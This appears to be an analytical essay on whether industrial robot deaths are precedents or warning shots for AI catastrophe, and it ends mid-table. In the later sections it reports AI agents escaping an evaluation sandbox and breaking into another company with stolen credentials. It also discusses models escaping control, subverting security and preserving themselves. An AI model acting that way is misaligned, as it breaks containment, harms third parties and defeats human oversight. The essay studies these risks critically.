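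The central concept is the hazard. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and adopts her definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. In a robot factory, a person inside the work envelope of a powered arm is a hazard. Whether the arm injures that person depends on another event, such as a part arriving or a hand brushing a switch. Designers cannot control every such trigger, so they try to keep the system out of the hazardous state, for instance by preventing anyone from entering while the power is on.

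A person or a computer must control a system to keep it out of such states. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to observe and act on the system, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Without these, the controller may take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long. The robot deaths fit these categories well. Urada's robot could not observe him, his co-workers had no accurate model of how it worked, and the die-casting arm continued its action for too long.

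Leveson treats operator error as a product of the operator's working environment. On that view, NIOSH stopped too early when it named the die-cast operator's behaviour as the possible major factor in his death. Dobbe describes two car crashes in which companies or journalists also focused on the operator. In one, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. In its first statement, Tesla stressed that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, acknowledged errors by Brown and the truck driver, but also found that Tesla's design let a driver disengage from driving for long periods and that the system could not have identified the crossing truck.

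In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. These two investigations are good evidence for the precedent view because the cars used AI and the investigators still found faults in design and supervision much like those in the robot factories. But cars, like robot arms, do harm by hitting people, so the crashes are a weaker guide to AI that acts only through a computer network.

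Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. The die-casting robot killed a man while reliably carrying out its program. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) gives the opposite example of weather forecasts, which are sometimes wrong but which aviation can use safely because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. He criticises the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, for treating the reliability of a model's outputs as though it were the safety of the system around it.

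Confusing the two can lead engineers to remove protections that worked. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson revisits a software-controlled radiation machine that gave six people massive overdoses. Thirty years later, she finds, engineers still often replace hardware backups and interlocks with software, and many people still believe software does not fail.

Dobbe warned in 2022 that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer straightforwardly. Engineers set safety limits for a particular use in a particular place. The die-casting robot had one job, and the NIOSH team could measure the space around it. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything its customers will do with it. Dobbe therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests using simpler systems in many safety-critical settings. His conclusion is stricter than Schneier and Ottenheimer's because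 it would keep some of the most widely used AI out of those settings even if its makers obeyed every rule.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the broadest case that organisations fail in recurring ways whatever the technology. Their title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car makers who blamed crashes on drivers and roads. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance. People tend to think of disasters as freak events, they argue, when somebody usually knew of the danger beforehand and the organisation did not act. They name six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn, and illustrate each with past cases:

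- Organisations underestimate risk. Operators and regulators discounted early incidents with the Therac-25 because they were too confident in its design.
- Incentives push safety aside. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways.
- Constant haste uses up safety margins. The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner.
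- Staff and managers suppress bad news. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank revealed its exposure to rising interest rates, the risk department changed the model's assumptions.
- Sound components can make an unsafe system. Operators at Chernobyl insisted that they had followed procedure, and Kroll and colleagues attribute the disaster to interactions between parts that worked as designed.
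- Designers push responsibility onto operators. The pilots of Air France flight 447 took the blame for its crash partly because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that certification covered.

The last lesson applies directly to factory robots. When machines began to injure factory workers in large numbers, owners and designers blamed misuse. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 recommendation that if safety depends on something the worker does, the machine should be unable to proceed until he has done it. An interlocked gate follows that principle, which was nearly 70 years old when the die-cast operator walked or climbed past his gate.

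For AI, Kroll and colleagues point to companies that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, give safety reviewers no power to stop a release, and put a "human in the loop" who will take the blame. One of their examples is a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were trying to avoid bias. The harm was serious, but unlike the explosions and crashes on the list. The comparison is therefore more convincing as an account of how organisations miss problems than as a prediction of the consequences.

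Kroll and colleagues also describe a success in the software industry. Site reliability engineers at large internet companies agree with managers in advance how much downtime a service may have. If a service exceeds its limit, the company can delay new features. Managers can override the limit, but this requires a formal review. The practice works because outages hurt the company's own business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they argue, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation. That is a better reason for regulating than a list of deaths, because it explains why companies would leave some dangers alone. Kroll and colleagues add that companies can respond to rules with paperwork that changes nothing.

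### Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the process by which repeated success makes a known departure from safe practice seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had recorded erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion looked more tolerable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas originally someone would have had to prove it was safe. According to Vaughan, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed in it.

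A smaller version may have occurred at the die-casting plant. The operator had entered the robot's work envelope before unharmed, and each safe shift would have made fixing the gaps in the rail seem less urgent to his employer.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue that four mechanisms make AI companies prone to the same drift. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success gives false assurance. Divisions between departments keep warnings from people who could act on them, a problem they call structural secrecy. Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to trust the industry.

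The Challenger disaster illustrates the first two. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island illustrates structural secrecy. Operators there had got used to handling small faults informally, so information about the faults never reached people with the authority to respond. The 737 MAX illustrates weak oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

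Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at once in the leading AI companies. The companies race each other, and treat good benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model will be safe. Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products took priority over safety. The companies also write and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule, an investigator modelled on the NTSB, and staged releases in which a company must show evidence of safety before each new stage.

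They admit that their evidence does not prove normalization, since a company that revises its safety policy may be either lowering its standards or learning. They propose using the public revision histories to tell which, but leave this to future work. The company is probably learning if the changes follow new safety information, and probably lowering its standards if they follow competitors' moves and make the policy more permissive.

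Barkett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (systems that choose and carry out series of actions with software tools) escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The incident would count as normalization of deviance only if staff had known of the weakness in the containment and come to accept it.

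### Cases chosen because they ended in disaster

Kroll et al. and Barkett et al. both rely on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. More seriously, researchers chose these cases because they had ended badly.

Studying only disasters cannot show whether the faults found in them predict disasters. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and investigators find ignored warnings and weak oversight in 9 of the 10. If 891 of the other 990 organisations have the same faults, the disaster rate is 1 percent with or without them, so the faults do not help predict disasters. If only 91 of the 990 have them, the rate is 9 percent with the faults and about 0.1 percent without them, so the faults are a strong warning sign. The findings from the ten disasters are the same in both cases.

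Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, including oil and gas, healthcare and rail. But the reviewers collected studies that applied the concept of normalization of deviance, so this finding is unsurprising. And if the pattern is present almost everywhere, finding it at an AI company is only weak evidence that the company is heading for disaster.

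A rough calculation suggests that unsafe work on factory robots usually ended harmlessly. If each of the 6,200 robots in American workplaces in 1982 ran for 2,000 hours a year and broke down every 1,000 hours, there were about 12,400 breakdowns a year. Even if workers left the power on for only a tenth of the repairs, they entered a powered robot's work area more than 1,000 times a year, yet there were only two well-documented American deaths between 1979 and 1984. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and some deaths may have gone unrecorded. But workers plainly had a lot of experience of doing this unharmed, which is how the practice came to seem normal.

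Other researchers have started from organisations with good records. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises this work, known as high reliability theory, alongside Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow expected failures in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. High reliability researchers found organisations that had run such systems for long periods without a major accident, and attributed this to constant training, redundancy and a strong safety culture. One proposed way to reconcile the theories is that an accident that is inevitable in the long run may still take longer to happen than the system's working life. But researchers can't measure the risk by choosing organisations for their success, any more than by choosing them for their failure. They would have to select organisations before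 knowing the outcome, record their departures from safe practice, and follow them for years.

It is also hard to tell how much a particular remedy reduced accidents. In *Safety III* (2026), Leveson calls the reduction in aviation accidents "spectacular" and credits an approach that treats safety as a property of the whole system. But aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting improved over the same decades, so the falling accident rate alone does not show how much that approach contributed.

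Regulators can justify some measures without knowing how often drift leads to disaster. Independent investigations and no-fault reporting are fairly cheap, and reports of near misses would provide some of the missing information about harmless departures. Delaying or stopping the release of a valuable product costs far more, so whether it is justified depends on how often drift leads to disaster. The disasters are therefore a stronger argument for examining AI companies closely than for any particular limit on what they may build.

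The same organisational failure can also do very different amounts of harm depending on the machine. Poor supervision can kill one person at a die-casting machine and hundreds in an airliner. Kroll and colleagues nevertheless reject the debate about existential catastrophe, from which humanity does not recover, as a distraction from risks in real systems. Others use the same engineering tradition to study the dangers that Kroll and colleagues set aside. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's accident model to how people could lose control of AI systems.

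Barkett and colleagues also warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover and too little evidence to learn from. After the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, investigators could work out what had happened and propose reforms.

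## The view that one death is an early warning of catastrophe

Other writers share Barkett and colleagues' fear that the worst AI failure might leave nobody able to learn from it, so they look for a warning in much smaller accidents. *When robots kill*, a 2015 Guardian article by Seth Baum and Trevor White, described the contractor's death at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant as a canary in the coalmine. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group.

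Proponents argue that people neglect rare disasters they have not seen recently, and that a disaster caused by a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would leave no survivors to learn from it. They conclude that smaller accidents have to serve as reminders.

Psychologists have good evidence for the first step. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, a habit called the availability heuristic. But the same habit makes people overestimate dangers they have just seen on the news, so a vivid reminder can lead people who underestimated a risk to overestimate it.

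The second step holds only for existential disasters, because only those make it impossible to learn from the failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population from which humanity eventually recovers. Many possible AI disasters would be worse than the death of one contractor but short of human extinction, and survivors could learn far more about AI from them than from a factory accident. That would be a terrible way to learn, so it is still reasonable to want an earlier reminder.

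*Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology* (White and Baum, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the law. It argues that no legal system would be left after a global catastrophe to hold anyone liable, so the law must require precautions beforehand. It discusses medical technology, drones and consumer robots separately, as present-day liability problems. Williams's death belongs with these present-day problems, since a jury heard the case and found the manufacturer liable. So courts can already deal with the accidents that are supposed to remind people of catastrophe.

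### Attention and evidence

A writer who calls a death an early warning could be making either of two claims. The attention claim is that the death helps people notice a danger that others have already argued for without it. The evidence claim is that the death is a reason to think a catastrophe is more likely than it seemed before.

Baum and White's three steps support only the claim that the contractor's death might remind people of a risk they neglect. None of the steps implies that the death is evidence that a superintelligence disaster is more likely. The canary image is misleading here because a canary in a mine dies of the same gas that would kill the miners, so its death is evidence about the air. A reader who takes the image literally will conclude that the contractor's death is similar evidence about superintelligence.

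Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows what the evidence claim would need:

odds after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if the danger is real ÷ probability of the event if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. Calo told Popular Science that industrial robots kill about one person a year in the United States alone, so a death somewhere in 2015 was nearly certain whether or not such a catastrophe is coming. The estimate should therefore stay at 10 percent. An event three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise the odds to 1 to 3, or 25 percent.

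The two claims are easy to confuse even in everyday cases. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a blood test that led its author to give up an unhealthy habit. The test provided new information, because it found a high level of a fat in the author's own blood. Yet the author writes that nothing had changed about what they knew, and that seeing the numbers simply made the future feel real. Unlike the test, Baum and White's reminder is like hearing that a stranger has fallen off a ladder and deciding to see a doctor, which may be a good decision even though the fall is not a reason for it.

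The attention claim thus depends on a separate argument that the danger is real. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the two theses behind the usual argument about superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals give a system similar reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off. This argument doesn't depend on the Baunatal accident, which gives people who reject the theses no reason to reconsider.

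### Theories that connect small harms to large ones

Defenders of the evidence claim could still reply that small and large accidents have common causes. Three bodies of theory give some support to this, though each applies less well to factory robots than to AI.

In a 1984 book, the sociologist Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these normal accidents. Complex interactions are those in which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

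*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates the first condition with Three Mile Island, where a yellow maintenance tag hung over the indicator lights for valves in the emergency water lines, and operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. The safety pole at the Michigan die-casting plant similarly created a pinch point that went unnoticed. But the robot was only loosely coupled to everything else. When its arm stalled against the operator, the production cell stopped, and nobody at the next machine was in danger. Perrow classed most manufacturing as having simple interactions and loose coupling, and he expected accidents in such systems to stay small.

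Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that organisations running complex systems cannot prevent every accident, so they should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. They think AI companies are in a worse position than nuclear operators, who at least understand the physics of their reactors. Flaws can also stay hidden in systems that seem to work. Amateurs learned to beat KataGo, for example, a Go program far stronger than they were, by exploiting a weakness that its success had concealed.

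Many of the examples in the *Overview* are organisational accidents, in which staff, procedures and management fail together. In April 1979, less than three months after Williams died, a procedural failure and poor maintenance let anthrax spores escape from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Poor procedure may have contributed to Williams's death too, if Litton was right that Ford had let him in with the lockout off. Far more people died in Sverdlovsk because the laboratory held anthrax, whereas Ford's parts store held castings. An organisational theory can explain why accidents keep happening, but the possible size of an accident depends on what the organisation is handling.

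AI may differ most from factory machinery in its ability to spread, since a dangerous storage vehicle stays on its own rack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that anyone with access to an AI system's files can copy them, so a leaked system could spread beyond its developers' control. The copies would also share the same faults, so many could fail together, which is known as common-cause failure.

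Kasirzadeh's theory, the third, gives small harms a larger role. She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden, overwhelming disaster. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe how this could happen. An initial disturbance spreads through connected systems, grows as one failure overloads the next, and may push the whole past a threshold. In her example, set in 2040, fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use household devices to disable power grids, surveillance leads people to censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed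 before 2025. People might recover from any one of these, but each makes recovery from the others harder.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, small harms can help cause a catastrophe as well as being early signs of it, so preventing them lowers the risk directly. This does not apply to the robot deaths. Williams's death at a Ford plant was a disaster for his family, but it did not make the economy or the political system more fragile, and it had no obvious way of spreading. Kasirzadeh's account concerns small harms such as lost trust and insecure networks, and it would take many of them to cause a catastrophe.

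The hypothesis is hard to test. Societies repair damage, and Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries along a downward trend. The danger depends on whether harm accumulates faster than people repair it, and on where the threshold lies, a question she leaves for other work. Until researchers can estimate both, they will struggle to tell a dangerous accumulation from a run of unrelated misfortunes.

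### What a warning shot needs

A warning shot is a limited accident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives four criteria for a warning shot that would change what society does. The event should be timely enough for people to respond, visceral enough to make an impression, and sudden enough that people do not gradually get used to it. It should also be unexpected, because an event that people fully expected gives them no reason to change their beliefs.

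These tests mostly concern how an event affects its audience. A sudden and shocking event could pass them without indicating any larger danger, like a false fire alarm. To be informative, a warning shot must also share a mechanism with the larger danger. The three conditions are therefore a shared mechanism, enough visibility for people to learn what happened, and time to respond.

Whether Williams's death meets the first condition depends on what it is supposed to warn of. It was an excellent warning about other factory robots, since a powered machine struck a man inside its work envelope and many workers were about to enter others. If either Litton's account of the lockout or the family's complaint about missing protection was correct, the death also has something in common with a disaster caused by an AI company neglecting its safeguards. It has almost nothing in common with a superintelligence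 escaping control. Calo distinguishes industrial accidents from errors of autonomy, and notes that industrial robots repeat the same motions and generally cannot identify what they are handling. The feared superintelligence, by contrast, would be dangerous because it would understand its surroundings well enough to get around the people trying to stop it.

The death was not very visible either. It made national news four and a half years later because of the size of the jury's award, and even then the CDC overlooked it. Engineers at other plants could also learn little from the lawsuit about what to change.

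There was plenty of time to act on the warning. Williams died two and a half years before Urada and more than five years before the die-cast operator. People worried about superintelligence have had over four decades since his death. But a reminder loses its force over such a long period, which may be why editors have to revive the story on anniversaries.

A much less famous accident meets the first condition better. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of its reward while cleaning up the code. The training then rewarded what they had meant to discourage, and overnight the system began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. No one died, so the accident never had the appeal of a story about a killer robot. But a system that pursues the wrong objective effectively is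 much closer to what people fear from advanced AI than a cart that hits a man in a storage rack.

### Whether people would recognise a warning from AI

The first condition may be impossible to meet in the case that matters most to Baum and White. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and study. Any disaster that leaves survivors would almost have to come from a much less capable system, so people could reasonably doubt that it was evidence about superintelligence.

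*Preparing for a warning shot*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, considers that picture less likely than it once seemed. Developers keep changing their models, and a model can be very good at some tasks and poor at others. A model that expected its developers to replace it soon might, for example, try to escape before it could succeed. The post uses "warning shot" to mean a public display of misalignment (AI behaviour that its developers did not intend) that falls short of an existential disaster. No factory robot death would count, because those machines only followed stored steps.

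*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, sets a higher standard, requiring a model to show impressive technical ability while subverting security measures in a way that only misalignment could explain. This stricter standard would provide better evidence but leave less time to act on it because, as the post concedes, a model able to meet it might already have caused a catastrophe by other means.

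*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, still listed these questions as open: which events might serve as warning shots, which decision-makers each would persuade, what had turned past warnings into useful changes, and whether researchers could produce convincing warnings in controlled conditions. A staged demonstration can avoid the injuries an accident might cause, but sceptics can always say that the researchers arranged the result.

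When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many people immediately called it a warning. In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) recalled that some AI security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to move policymakers. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for safety, told Fortune that the incident should make people take loss of control seriously. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot".

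People who saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning disagreed about what to learn from it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented it mainly as a lesson for those who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. A security specialist told Kahn and Forlini that developers should put controls outside the model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders needed open models without restrictions, because closed ones had refused to help his staff analyse the attack.

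The response from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", fits the evidence claim well. According to The Indian Express, they accepted that companies had implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. They did not accept that humans were losing control, because the agents were still attempting their assigned tasks and people could intervene. The case for slowing development would be much stronger if agents repeatedly defeated serious efforts to contain them.

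Others thought the alarm excessive. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that commentators accepted a story that suited the industry, and that the agents were following a logical path out of an environment that OpenAI had failed to restrict properly. His point about the weak restrictions is well supported, but his claim that this was not hacking is harder to accept, because Kahn and Forlini report a break-in with stolen credentials. His suspicion about the industry's motives has some basis, since Kahn and Forlini also observe that a company that admits its model hacked another firm is boasting about the model too. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that if only the builders of a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks.

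Earlier warnings had been easier to overlook. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a report, released in August, in which OpenAI disclosed that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Those signs came weeks before the larger incident and shared a mechanism with it. The people best placed to respond could see them, so a visible warning can still go unrecognised.

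*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an explanation. Its author saw the arrival of ChatGPT as a warning only because of years spent thinking about what such a system would imply, and believes earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. If so, people need to know the argument for the danger before an accident can remind them of it, and Baum and White have the order partly reversed.

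Even a warning that everyone understands may not change what companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, and finds that a warning shot on its own has little effect. A simplified version of the model shows why. Let W be the prize for deploying first, and D the cost of a disaster, which falls on everyone. A company puts the chance that its own system is safe at p and the chance that its rival's is safe at q. If the loser gets nothing, then:

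- going first is worth pW − (1 − p)D;
- letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − q)D;
- the advantage of going first is the difference, pW + (p − q)D.

If the company thinks both systems are equally safe, the last term is zero, and learning that a disaster would be worse than expected does not reduce the pressure to go first. If it trusts its own system more, a larger D increases that pressure. With W at 100, p at 0.8 and q at 0.7, raising D from 100 to 1,000 doubles the advantage of going first from 90 to 180.

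The comparison assumes that somebody will deploy. If D is 1,000, going first is worth −120 to the company, which is worse than the zero it would get if neither side deployed. A warning could therefore make an agreement not to deploy more attractive even while it intensifies the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also allows that a severe enough warning would work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable. By White and Baum's reasoning, developers would have to pay before a catastrophe, because no court would exist afterwards to collect the money.

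## Two opposite objections to the comparison

Making developers pay in advance makes sense only if a catastrophe is a real possibility. Some critics think citing robot deaths makes a catastrophe seem more likely than it is, because the workers died in ordinary industrial accidents. Others think the comparison makes AI look too manageable. People could learn from a death in a factory because everyone else survived, but the worst AI failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

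### Ordinary workplace deaths

After the contractor's death at Baunatal in 2015, Ryan Calo said such accidents were fairly common. He added in a Vox interview that bees or sharks kill more people in the United States than robots do. The comparison puts the headlines in proportion but doesn't account for exposure, because almost everyone encounters bees while few people work within reach of a robot arm.

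Chrisley (2015), in *Robots can't kill you*, pointed out that the 2015 accident was "strikingly similar" to Urada's death 34 years earlier. In both, a robot arm crushed a man against metal while he worked within its reach. The resemblance counts against treating the deaths as a series that leads to intelligent machines, since in such a series the 2015 death should have looked different from Urada's.

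Calo also worried that fear of robots could lead to deaths. He told Popular Science a story about a driverless car that has to hit either a grocery cart or a stroller. The car is 20 times safer than a human driver, but it hits the stroller. The headline reads "Robot Kills Baby to Save Groceries", and driverless cars are delayed by a decade. In a region where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, cars that safe would kill about 50, so a ten-year delay could lead to up to 9,500 additional deaths. This estimate depends on the car being 20 times safer, which Calo assumed. When nobody knows whether a new machine is safer than what it replaces, caution may save lives.

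Calo did not think people should stop worrying about AI. Earlier in 2015 he had signed an open letter about its rapid progress, according to Robohub's *A responsible approach to artificial intelligence* (2015). In Holland Michel's interview *Ryan Calo*, he said fear of robots was not exactly irrational, although people react to them more viscerally than to other technologies. The University of Washington's news article on his research, *Robotics and the law* (2015), opened with the Baunatal headlines and reported his view that it was urgent to work out how the law should deal with robots.

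Calo expected new kinds of accident from robots with emergent behaviour, meaning useful behaviour that surprises the people who wrote the software. His example was a Google program that had labelled a photograph of two people of colour as gorillas. If physical robots surprised their makers like this, he thought, the victims would be less likely to have made a mistake themselves. He therefore considered Baunatal the wrong accident to worry about, because the robot there had nothing new about it.

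Andrew Osborne, a systems engineer and activist in the British trade union Unite, had a different complaint. A robot arm had once hit him in the head. In *Are the machines about to kill us and take over?*, he noted that the Baunatal death made international news only because it involved a robot, and that it set off jokes about a robot apocalypse. In 2013–14, 136people in the United Kingdom died from injuries at work, mostly without such attention.

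Osborne called "human error" the automatic response of management. He argued that nobody needs to stand next to a live arm. An engineer can reprogram one from outside its reach, using a laptop connected to its controller. Someone who has to loosen a bolt on the arm can press the emergency stop first. If the contractor was close to an arm that could still move, investigators should ask about the supervisors and the crew refitting the machine as well as the man who died.

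Osborne relied on press reports and believed the contractor had been reprogramming the robot, but Volkswagen's spokesman said the team was installing it. Osborne's question applies in either case. A powered arm is also harder to excuse in 2015 than in 1981, when workers programmed many robots by steering the arm under power from close by.

Osborne ended with the Piper Alpha oil rig, where 167 workers died in 1988, to argue against politicians who wanted to cut safety regulation. He agreed with the precedent view that the deaths call for stricter rules, but he wanted those rules for all dangerous work, with or without a robot. On his reading, a more intelligent machine would not have changed the cause of the accident. That is a good reason not to treat Baunatal as a sign of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a badly managed company would be safe with a more powerful machine.

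### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI itself in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, not as a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that it will change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. "Normal" does not mean unimportant here, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

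Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from factories. Electric power brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Much factory work now consists of controlling machines, by monitoring lines, programming robots and dealing with malfunctions, and they expect a growing share of all jobs to consist of controlling AI in a similar way. The deaths of Williams and Urada, who were both dealing with malfunctions, show that controlling machines can be dangerous.

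In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI accidents much as an engineer would treat industrial ones. They hold developers and the organisations that use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents, expect market pressure to be enough in many cases, and want regulation to fill the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for caution, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Those are only a few companies in one industry. They also give a counterexample, social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and market pressure worked badly. Harm from the factory robots was easy to trace because the worker's body was against the machine.

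Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by AI behaviour that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero once people know more. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle it beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should pay for research on speculative risks and avoid drastic restrictions based on them.

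*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes both the category and the low priority it implies. The asteroid example supports the reply as much as the essay. A risk that may be zero can still justify preparation if preparing takes longer than finding out whether the risk is real. Astronomers had seven years to measure YR4's path, but nobody knows how much time there would be to settle the question for AI.

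Narayanan and Kapoor are stricter than many of their critics about using past accidents to estimate the danger. They argue that people can base a probability on a set of similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a precise model, as poker players do, and that neither exists for AI catastrophe. If they are right, counting robot deaths cannot establish the probability of one. They also point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it is skewed toward the accidents that journalists choose to cover. But they do use past technologies to predict that AI will spread slowly, assuming that old patterns hold unless there is specific evidence against them.

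Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, limits that prediction. Slow adoption should delay AI's effects on jobs, but it does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. The original essay also placed most of the risk in the use of AI rather than its development, but the agents in the Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company during an evaluation.

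So a "normal" technology can still cause a good deal of harm. A reviewer of the 2025 essay, writing in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, predicts that the label will lead to misreading, and notes that the argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that generative AI causes now, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some critics add that warnings about catastrophe are themselves harmful because they draw attention away from people AI already harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment that answers the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post piece in which critics accused researchers of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. Some people also suspect that technology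 companies benefit when the public debates the distant future.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each person saw five headlines with short opening texts on one theme, either existential risk from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

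Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the results for those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

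| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
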